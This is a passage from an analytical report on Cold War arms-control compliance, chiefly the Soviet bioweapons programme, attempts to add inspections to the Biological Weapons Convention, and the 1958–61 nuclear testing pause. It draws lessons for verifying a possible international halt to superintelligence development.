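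Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the deaths, and he believed the KGB and the army had lied to him about them. As president of Russia, he told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. In May he said publicly that "our military development was the cause" of the outbreak. By then he had issued a decree ending the programme, but he never kept his promise to dismiss the officers who had run it. Alibekov defected to the United States that autumn, changed his name to Ken Alibek and described much that Pasechnik had not known.

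### How the 1994 study traced the leak

With Yeltsin in power, Meselson could finally go to Sverdlovsk, and he led teams there in June 1992 and August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) investigates where the victims were when they were exposed to the spores.

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team rebuilt them from other sources. The best was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. The researchers compared it with gravestones in the anthrax victims' section of a cemetery and with notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families, about where each person had lived and worked. After removing three people whose tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and adding one unidentified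 man, they had 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

The investigators knew where 66 of these 77 patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations fell inside a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients lived in the strip but had probably spent their days outside it. Farther out, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away.

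Wind records and the movements of five army reservists dated the release to Monday 2 April. The reservists lived and worked outside the strip, but had attended classes that began that day at a base next to Compound 19. The first patient fell ill two days later. In that time, according to the city's airport records, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and for the rest of the month it did so less than 2 percent of the time. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases followed the direction of the wind that day.

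The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab* quotes Meselson as calling the result "definitive proof". It proved that the anthrax came from Compound 19 and that the Soviet government had lied, but the purpose of the work was still open to argument. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount consistent with defensive research. American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds, and William Patrick, a veteran of the American programme, said they had "hooted" at the estimate. People from the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a plant that was producing anthrax. If so, the work was plainly forbidden, but the evidence for this comes from witnesses rather than the map.

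The number of deaths is also uncertain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put it at about 105, and some early press reports claimed a thousand. Meselson and colleagues checked their total against several independent sources and thought the official list might include most or all of the dead, so a figure close to 66 is much better supported than the higher ones.

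### Why Moscow cheated

In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not definitively establish why the Soviet Union wanted germ weapons or whom it meant to use them against. The bombers that would have carried the weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. The book also reports no sign of a working germ warhead for a long-range missile, which leaves Europe and China as the likely targets. Carus (2014), reviewing the book, found it hard to believe that a programme so massive had such limited means of delivery, and suspected there was more to discover.

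The best evidence concerns people who stood to gain from the programme. Soviet biology was weak in 1970 because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and for decades scientists could not openly teach genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted his country to catch up with the West. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum urging the use of the new biology for weapons, since that was the surest way to get money for the field. Zilinskas repeats a possibly apocryphal remark by Ovchinnikov that nobody would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who had headed the germ programme since the 1950s, needed a new purpose for it because colleagues in the ministry considered it useless.

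Nearly all the scientists interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the programme's most important backer. Their agreement is impressive, but they may have been repeating the same institutional lore. Pasechnik, for example, knew the memorandum's contents only from friends. The account explains who asked for the programme better than it explains why the leadership agreed. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military detail and left such decisions to the defence ministry, so a few determined people could probably push a project far without much opposition. But somebody senior approved an expensive programme that would violate a treaty the country was about to sign.

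Many people inside the programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had sat through briefings in which the KGB claimed this without ever offering proof. Some found the briefings crude, and others may have accepted them. There is much less reason to think that the leaders were convinced. Zilinskas judges that senior intelligence officers had access to raw reports and would have known that the American programme had closed. Soviet spies never found a secret American laboratory in the following two decades. In August 1972 Soviet officials toured the former American germ weapons buildings and complained that the visit was superficial, but their complaint is weak evidence of their motives, because Moscow had already decided to expand its own programme.

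American intelligence may have made the suspicion worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead the Soviet Union about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive germ programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971 and stopped it by the middle of that year. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, drew attention to the affair in *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and asked whether the Americans had been too clever.

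The messages reached Moscow while Soviet leaders were deciding whether to violate the treaty, so they could have influenced the decision. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake", and Bangor Daily News quoted their suggestion that it may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, having interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, he did not think the operation had affected the decision to violate the treaty. He added that the Central Committee papers he had seen never mention it. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years earlier. The operation certainly took place, but nobody has shown that it had any effect.

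Soviet leaders may instead have believed Nixon and seen a chance to exploit his decision. The CISSM slides list the chance of a one-sided advantage among the motives, citing Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978 and described the Soviet signature of the convention as a cynical deception. Zilinskas adds that the General Staff, which thought the United States was ahead in the overall balance of forces, wanted a weapon that its enemies did not know about and could not prepare for. Much of this is informed conjecture, since he reconstructs it from general studies of Soviet planning that never mention biology. If he is right, the American renunciation made cheating more attractive, the opposite of what advocates of unilateral restraint would hope for.

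The lack of inspections cannot have been a motive by itself, since most members of the BWC were equally free to cheat and, as far as anyone knows, did not. But it removed a reason to reject the programme. Zilinskas includes the high probability of keeping the programme secret among six factors behind the decision, and the scale of the cover stories confirms that Moscow cared a great deal about not being caught.

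The clearest sign that inspections mattered comes from 1986, when the Soviet Union was negotiating the ban on chemical weapons and its leaders realised that foreign inspectors might one day visit their chemical and biological sites. That November the Politburo began to discuss destroying the germ stockpiles and the lines for filling weapons. The military obtained repeated delays, so the destruction apparently did not start until 1989, and advanced research continued throughout. Still, the prospect of inspections did more to reduce the stockpile than eleven years of legal obligation had done. Because this account comes from the leadership's own papers, it is good evidence of what inspections might have changed in the 1980s, but it does not show whether Brezhnev would have turned down the programme in 1971 if the treaty had provided for them.

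### What the violation cost

The only people known to have died from the programme in large numbers were Soviet citizens at Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton report that the victims' families apparently never received the increased pensions that Yeltsin promised. The government also kept scarce scientific talent working for two decades on weapons it never used. The military, which had not been enthusiastic at the start, still stocked only the older kinds of agent in 1990, when the genetically engineered ones were just becoming ready.

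Moscow suffered little for being found out. The Sverdlovsk accusations damaged its reputation in the 1980s and gave the Reagan administration an argument against trusting it. But once Pasechnik had supplied proof, the United States and Britain kept quiet, and in July 1991 Bush signed START with a government that was still lying to him about its germ weapons. He had good reasons, since the missiles were the greater danger and Gorbachev might have fallen from power. A future cheat could still conclude that other governments will overlook a violation when they want something more important.

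For other countries, the main harm was a danger they did not know they faced. In Zilinskas's view, the NATO countries would have been badly prepared for an attack with these weapons. After the Soviet collapse, American and European taxpayers helped pay to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to legitimate work. Fears that the scientists would sell their skills abroad mostly proved unfounded. According to the CISSM slides, ten to twelve went to Iran, none of them from Biopreparat's four main institutes.

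Carus thinks the programme may have been the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War. It probably was the most serious breach of a promise, but as far as anyone can tell it had much less effect on the balance of power, because American nuclear forces still deterred the Soviet Union while it cheated. Misjudging Soviet compliance therefore did not gravely endanger the United States, but misjudging compliance with a halt to superintelligence might.

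The Soviet government also damaged trust in the treaty by making false accusations. From 1949 onwards it repeatedly claimed that the United States was using germ weapons, most famously in the Korean War. Leitenberg calls all these charges fabrications.

### Other violations and accusations

Iraq and South Africa also built germ weapons after signing the BWC. Iraq signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, when the UN Security Council required it to after the Gulf War, so its pre-war arsenal violated the treaty's purpose more clearly than its terms. It then hid what remained from UN inspectors who had far greater powers than the BWC gives anyone. While those inspectors were working there, according to the CISSM slides, Russia was negotiating to sell Iraq a complete replacement for the plant where it had made its germ weapons. South Africa became a full member in 1975. In 1981 its apartheid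 government began Project Coast, a chemical and biological programme that worked through front companies and made poisons for use against the government's opponents. Much of what the public knows about it came out in 1998 at the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of apartheid. The BWC's own procedures did not expose either programme, or the Soviet one.

The United States still accuses several countries of breaking the treaty. The State Department's annual report on arms control compliance (2025) covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the BWC. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department's assessment that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and has had some capability since at least the 1960s. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the concerns about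 China were military research on germs and toxins, some of it using AI, and a failure to disclose past work.

The suspicion of Russia is older and better grounded, because a real programme existed there and no outsider has been able to confirm that it stopped. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and now says that the Soviet Union did only defensive work. Three military laboratories that belonged to the Soviet programme remain closed to foreigners. In 2012 Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the arms that future technology would make possible, and his defence minister promised to develop the kinds of weapons he had named. By 2022 the State Department was stating outright that Russia maintains an offensive programme. A decade earlier, Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought Russia might have kept part of the old programme, but allowed that "perhaps the situation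 is better than might be feared".

Russia rejects the charge. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman who dismissed one of the American reports as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of financing a military germ programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Its generals displayed orders to destroy samples of dangerous germs and said the orders were an attempt to hide the evidence. The Intercept (2022) pointed out that destroying the samples was a sensible precaution against an accidental release, since Russian forces later shelled Kharkiv, where one of the laboratories stood.

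Russia brought the accusation to a special meeting of BWC members that September. Parachini (2022) warned that Russia might also use the treaty's next review conference to spread the story and block stronger measures. In the autumn Russia took its case to the Security Council, the first time any BWC member had used the treaty's Article VI complaints procedure. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

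## Attempts to add inspection to the germ weapons ban

A halt to superintelligence would be easier to negotiate if governments could sign a ban first and settle the inspections later. The BWC is a good test of this approach because its members have been discussing how to add inspections for more than thirty years. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention has 189 parties and still no inspection body.

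### Why laboratories are hard to inspect

A weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, and its fermenters have so many peaceful uses that people working on early controls even considered restricting breweries, as Lewis recalls. A government that expects inspectors can also sterilise its tanks, keep one vial of the strain and regrow its stock within weeks after they leave, whereas a country that scrapped its missiles before an inspection would need years to rebuild them.

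In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding consider hostile intent almost impossible to prove. They would instead grade laboratories on things an auditor can observe, such as whether they hold dangerous germs without good reason, how well managers supervise the work and how open the laboratory is to outside review. A bad grade could justify an investigation without anyone having to allege a weapons programme.

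The assessment by Bijl and colleagues would probably catch careless laboratories more easily than secret ones. It counts inadequate containment against a laboratory, but Western visitors to former Soviet sites became suspicious because the containment was much stronger than the current work required. A well-run weapons laboratory might do badly only on openness, and so might an honest company, because firms and governments fear that auditors will steal secrets or weaken their biotechnology industries.

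### The American, British and Russian visits

After Pasechnik's defection, Gorbachev invited American and British officials to visit suspect Soviet sites, at first without conditions. The British weapons inspector David Kelly writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that by late 1990 Gorbachev's officials expected to visit Western sites in return. The Western teams went in January 1991, and their Soviet hosts gave no credible explanation for much of what the teams saw.

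That December a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had belonged to the programme that Nixon closed. In Arkansas they saw dilapidated storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons, and in Utah they saw a test range that still worked. They claimed that the United States had mothballed its programme rather than ended it. Kelly dismisses this as an obvious attempt to match Western accusations. But the visit didn't settle the matter, because old equipment can look like either the remains of a programme or a reserve for a new one.

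In September 1992, a few months after Yeltsin admitted the Soviet violation, the three governments agreed on more formal terms for the visits. Russia would open any non-military biological site at any time on 24 hours' notice, as long as visitors respected commercial secrets. The governments also planned to exchange scientists and share information about their past weapons programmes, but they soon became preoccupied with how to arrange visits to military sites and did little else.

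The first exercise under the agreement was a Russian inquiry that November into Pasechnik's old institute. American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian commissioners looked on. The commissioners concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper. The observers found the inquiry superficial and were unhappy about some of the work still under way.

American and British teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they found evidence of the old programme, including large production facilities hardened against attack, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapons-filling lines. But Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. The Russians defined a site by its legal owner, so they would open a neighbour's buildings only if the visitors gave up one of their four site choices.

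When Russian teams made their return visits in February and March 1994, they asked to see two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, one of which, in Indiana, had been equipped to make anthrax weapons during the Second World War. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let them in. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. The visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went much more smoothly. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, but with help from government advisers it showed them that it had only packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops.

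After those last visits, negotiators met in London in April 1994 to write rules for future ones, which would have limited each visit to two days. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their former weapons programmes. Russia did not give its account until October, and it fell well short of what they expected. Russia never opened its military laboratories. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to his American counterpart, Warren Christopher, who did not reply, and the process ended there. Kelly blames a lack of resolve on all sides, and adds that the United States and Britain had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed.

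Kelly still considers the process a significant achievement. It confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites the teams visited, and it led Russia to destroy some equipment at Obolensk, another of Biopreparat's institutes. The visitors had more help than most inspectors would have, since Russia's president had admitted the earlier violation and defectors had told them what to look for, but they never established whether Russia was obeying the treaty. However, the rules limited sampling and kept them out of neighbouring buildings, so their failure is stronger evidence against weak inspections than against inspections in general.

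### Declarations and the expert study

Since 1987, the BWC's members have exchanged annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories and disease outbreaks. In 1991 they added questions about defence research and past weapons programmes. The declarations are not legally binding, and no international body checks them.

For decades most members did not file declarations. Participation has improved. The monitoring service CBW Events (2025) reported 117 declarations for 2025, the sixth record year in a row. Even so, about seventy members had filed nothing. Giordano says the declarations vary in quality. Kelly thought the questions about past programmes required too little information to show how large a programme had been or what it had achieved.

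In September 1991 the members also asked an Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, monitoring scientific publications, taking samples and interviewing staff. The group's *Report* (1993) concluded that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden work from permitted work. Some combinations looked more useful. For example, inspectors could compare what they find at a plant with its declaration of what it produces. But the experts warned that combining measures could also make some of their weaknesses worse.

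They also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. Together with the Evans visit, the trials suggest that Pfizer's fears were exaggerated. The trials were friendly, though, and a company might reasonably worry more about inspectors from a rival country.

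### The failed protocol

The study encouraged the members to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and talks began in January 1995. By the spring of 2001, the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had prepared a compromise text. It would have required governments to declare the laboratories and factories most relevant to the treaty, and created an international organisation to visit some of these sites and investigate suspected violations.

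In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He argued that it would not make cheating easier to detect, would do little to deter it, and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. According to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), other governments knew that Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well. Kelly names the drug industry's anger over the 1994 visits, an earlier experiment with inspections, as one of the causes of the permanent system's defeat.

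Critics of the protocol feared that it would give false assurance. A government could pass every inspection at its declared sites while making weapons elsewhere, then point to its clean record when accused. The Russian inquiry of 1992 had shown how easily officials could clear a suspect institute.

Supporters answered that inspections can deter cheats even if they don't catch all of them. A government that could no longer risk making weapons in its declared vaccine plants would have to build secret plants, which would cost more and leave more for spies and defectors to discover. The best historical evidence for this view is that the Politburo decided to discuss destroying its germ stockpiles once it expected foreign inspectors.

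The critics were probably right that the protocol could not have proved that a country was complying. But it probably would not have left Washington worse informed, since American intelligence agencies would have kept watching and the United States would not have had to trust a clean report. False assurance was a greater danger for governments without such agencies, or for any government looking for an excuse not to act. Washington was also partly responsible for the draft's weakness, because Tóth had accepted several American demands, which made it harder for him to resist other countries that opposed stronger measures.

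The negotiators worked by consensus, so they could not continue once the United States refused. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025), some delegations wanted to carry on and could have done so under a different rule.

A serious problem with signing a ban first and adding inspections later is that, once the ban is in force, a country can keep the ban and reject the inspections, and the others have little left to offer or withhold. Rivals have occasionally added checks after signing. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better checks for their 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests. But the United States had refused to ratify the treaty until then, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. By the time the BWC's members discussed a protocol, the convention's three sponsoring governments had long since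 ratified it.

Governments could avoid this problem by delaying a halt's entry into force until they had agreed on inspections. In the meantime, they would lack the binding halt that signing first was supposed to provide.

### Trump's proposal to use AI

Members returned to verification in 2022, when their review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the group's seven topics, which include compliance and verification, scientific cooperation, and help for countries that suffer a germ attack.

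On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this as a meaningful change in rhetoric because American officials had long avoided committing to verification. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

Very little followed Trump's speech. He had spent less than two of its 58 minutes on the subject, and the White House published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). The United States submitted no working paper to the group's December session, but Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. He suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic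 DNA. He mentioned verification again at the end but did not connect it to AI.

AI could be valuable for comparing declarations with publications and trade records, which it can do much faster than people, and it might help inspectors decide where to look. But it cannot show what is inside a laboratory that a government refuses to open, and a government running a secret programme would control much of the data. Giordano also warns that cheats could adapt the same algorithms to evade detection.

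### The negotiations in 2026

The working group's December 2025 session ended without a final report. According to CBW Events (2025), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had warned delegates that failure could delay progress until 2028. The annual meeting of members that followed could not agree on its programme of work or rules of procedure, according to its official report (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). Russia had been blocking the rules for years over how observers could take part.

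The group made more progress in February. Delegates agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a new working group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They disagreed about what the new group should discuss. Some objected to the phrase "possible legally-binding measures" because they thought no voluntary system could work. The United States wanted to concentrate on the articles that ban germ weapons and require members to destroy them. Many other delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

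By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, formally or in informal talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this agreement is provisional, since any member can reopen a paragraph if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised most of the recent objections, and a week before the session their ministers had promised to cooperate more closely on the BWC. American delegates still questioned references to legally binding measures, so Trump's speech had not removed the old US reservations.

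Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process risked "imploding" without an agreement. The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, the 2027 conference can create the new working group, which would start discussing what verification might involve. Inspectors could not enter a laboratory without a further agreement.

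## The unverified halt to nuclear testing, 1958–1961

From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused their nuclear tests without a treaty or inspectors. Each government said it would refrain as long as the others did. Of all the Cold War cases, this comes closest to an AI halt without verification, because the three countries kept their weapons but stopped an activity they needed to make better ones. Designers can work out a new bomb on paper, but they can't be sure it works until they explode one. The pause therefore limited the development of nuclear weapons in a way similar to how a ban on large training runs would limit the development of AI.

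### How the pause began

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower complained to Khrushchev that Moscow had promised in "bold headlines" not to test again, then added "in small type" that it might. According to McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, Eisenhower went ahead with the American series and ordered extra tests in case he later decided to stop testing.

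American officials disagreed about who would benefit from a pause. The Pentagon believed that the United States led in packing explosive power into light warheads, and that the Soviet Union would narrow the gap if both kept testing. It still opposed a halt that didn't include verification and wider disarmament measures, partly because American laboratories would have to drop some of their research. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, thought a pause would help the United States because it was ahead. McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union, which was behind, proposed one.

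That summer, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. Herbert Scoville of the CIA describes their conclusions in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. An explosion in the open air sends out pressure waves, a radio signal and radioactive debris, so the scientists thought a worldwide network could identify one as small as a kiloton, about a fifteenth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Underground explosions were harder to identify because they trap their debris and may produce only seismic waves.

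Western scientists calculated that telling one-kiloton underground tests from earthquakes would take about 650 stations. The Soviet side proposed 100. The two sides compromised on a network designed to identify tests of five kilotons, which required 160 to 170 stations on land, including 15 to 20 in the Soviet Union. Each station would have about 30 specialists. Even this network would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year that only a visit could explain. Inspectors would have to look for fresh tunnels and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

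The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open. Both sides hurried to test before that date. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the American pause had begun. Eisenhower protested publicly but did not resume testing. The pause started before anyone had built the network the experts recommended.

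### How the promises loosened

The last American tests before the pause included underground explosions meant to show how well seismographs could detect them. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that the results put the limit of detection nearer 20 kilotons than five. A treaty would then need many more stations and inspections, or would have to permit fairly large underground tests. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that this finding turned out to be wrong. If so, American negotiators were asking for more intrusive monitoring than they needed, and the Soviet Union was refusing it.

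By February 1959 Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, no longer expected the Soviet Union to sign an acceptable treaty. He told a White House meeting that the United States would now aim to avoid blame for the talks' failure. The talks continued anyway, and the United States extended its pause in testing to the end of the year. The Soviet Union promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

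On 29 December Eisenhower let the American promise lapse. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he declared the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any tests in advance. He also said that weapons research would continue. He had already approved a series of secret experiments, each with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT, far too small for the Geneva network to have detected. McDonnell thinks such experiments at least violated the spirit of the pause.

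France had made no promise to stop testing, and in February 1960 it exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara. The Soviet Union could then say that a Western ally was testing while the Soviets refrained. On 15 May 1961 Moscow threatened to resume testing if France continued. The United States later replied that France had not tested since that warning, according to a chronology in the nuclear archive of the human rights group ICAAD.

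The two sides nearly reached an agreement in the spring of 1960. Eisenhower proposed banning all tests except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75. Khrushchev accepted the outline and suggested an unverified pause on the smaller tests for four or five years, and Eisenhower offered two. Both leaders were therefore willing to rely on a promise for the tests they couldn't verify, as long as a treaty covered the rest. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit at which they might have settled the details collapsed.

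President John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961 under pressure to resume testing. American intelligence agencies reported in April that the Soviet Union probably hadn't tested in secret, because being caught would do it too much political damage. But Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff warned in May that the risk of secret tests would grow with time. After a hostile meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna in June, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets got the blame. In July his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended preparing to test again.

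### The Soviet tests of 1961

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded the first bomb two days later, on 1 September. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, American intelligence had learned of the announcement shortly beforehand.

Kennedy counted more than 40 Soviet tests in two months. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, lists 59 for all of 1961, after none in 1959 or 1960. The largest took place over Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports 24 atmospheric tests there between September and November 1961, with a combined yield of 86.2 megatons. The same number of atmospheric tests there in 1958 had yielded 16.2 megatons.

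One bomb, tested on 30 October, accounted for more than half of the total yield in 1961. People who worked on the test reported 58 megatons, which Khalturin and colleagues prefer to the official Russian figure of 50. The bomb was a reduced version of a 100-megaton design. Seven weeks before the test, Khrushchev had told India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the biggest bomb of the series would be 20 megatons.

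The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961) also records Khrushchev's stated reasons for resuming tests. He complained that France had kept testing, that the West had tested more overall and that its inspection plans were "in essence" espionage. He added that all sides had continued to make bombs during the pause. American analysts gave more weight to the Soviet military's needs, especially in missile defence work, and to the Berlin crisis, in which Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West into concessions.

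McDonnell attributes the collapse largely to growing American doubts about detecting secret tests and to the leaders' turn towards short-term aims. The doubts help explain why no treaty replaced the pause, but they are a weaker explanation for why it was the Soviet Union that ended it.

### How long Moscow had prepared

The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, a secret estimate dated 7 September 1961, judged that Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to resume testing, and that "contingent" preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months. The best evidence comes from Russian publications after the Cold War. Khalturin and colleagues conclude from them that the Soviet military built a large new area on Novaya Zemlya during the pause, especially for tests at around the 100-megaton level. Building it would have taken longer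 than the few weeks between late July and September. But the work could have been a precaution, so it doesn't prove that Moscow meant to break its promise from the start.

The Soviet preparations did not break the promise either, because it covered only explosions. The United States had openly continued its own research but was much less ready to test. It resumed underground testing on 15 September with a series put together so hastily that it had little scientific value, according to one assessment McDonnell cites. It did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union.

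Kennedy said in a televised address (The White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962) that the Soviet tests had not given Moscow nuclear superiority, but had produced a mass of data that its laboratories could build on for two or three years. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had found the Soviet Union catching up in many areas, according to Time's *Decision to Test*. Kennedy was arguing for American atmospheric tests and had good reason to exaggerate the Soviet gains, so his admission that they fell short of superiority is fairly convincing.

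### The dispute over inspections

Talks on a complete ban continued after the pause ended, as did the dispute over yearly inspections, which had begun well before the 1963 deadlock that Daley describes. The United States originally wanted to inspect a fifth of the unexplained seismic events on Soviet territory, which it estimated would mean 20 visits a year. The table gives the figures reported in Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and by Burr and Montford.

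| Date | American figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how they would work. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, saw no evidence that Moscow would accept that compromise. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he wondered whether the Soviet Union wanted a ban at all. Conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on a system that no one could cheat.

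Khrushchev told the British ambassador that scientists who favoured inspections were trying to bring spies into his country. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that governments refuse inspections because of what else the inspectors would see. It also suggests that agreeing on a number between three and five visits might not have been enough, since even three would have let foreign inspectors into the country.

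The three governments avoided the dispute by banning only the tests they could detect from outside. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. In April 1959, the United States had suggested banning only atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev had called the idea "deceptive to the world". According to a Hoover Institution paper by James Goodby, Moscow had also worried that the Americans and British would have a technical advantage in underground testing.

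The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and the fallout from them, but it did little to slow weapons development. Burr and Montford think it even helped that development by making underground tests routine. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists 9 Soviet nuclear explosions in 1964 and 31 in 1978, including some for peaceful purposes such as engineering. Kennedy's generals had accepted the treaty only on conditions that included further testing and better American monitoring.

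### Restraint without trust, or time to prepare

Advocates of a halt can point out that the pause lasted 34 months, through a change of president, the U-2 affair and much of the Berlin crisis. Scoville had predicted that Moscow "would openly abrogate such an agreement before risking being caught in a violation", and Moscow did end the pause openly. The pause also counts somewhat against Mahmood's version of the rule, that no agreement has constrained a trailing power before it gave up the race. The Soviet Union was behind and still competing, yet it stopped testing for nearly three years. McGuire could fairly reply that parallel promises are not an arms control agreement, and that Moscow resumed testing when it wanted to.

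During the pause, each side could detect a sizeable atmospheric test with its own instruments. The tests that the Soviet Union most wanted in 1961 were too large to hide, so Soviet leaders had to break the pause openly. They could violate the BWC in secret, because a germ laboratory produces nothing that a seismograph or an aircraft can detect from outside. The pause is therefore good evidence that rivals will keep an informal promise when a serious breach would be obvious, but much weaker evidence about promises they could break in secret.

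Kennedy drew a harsher lesson, saying in his address that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that the Soviet Union had used the talks to keep the West from testing while it prepared its own tests. He did not think the United States could protect itself by staying equally ready to test, because good scientists in a free country would not spend years on an experiment that might never happen. Time reported that he wanted any future agreement to include inspections for test preparations as well as tests, which would have required still more access to Soviet territory. He was more flexible in practice, and in January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada while talks were under way. *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) nevertheless ruled out another indefinite pause, and he kept the test programme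 ready to resume.

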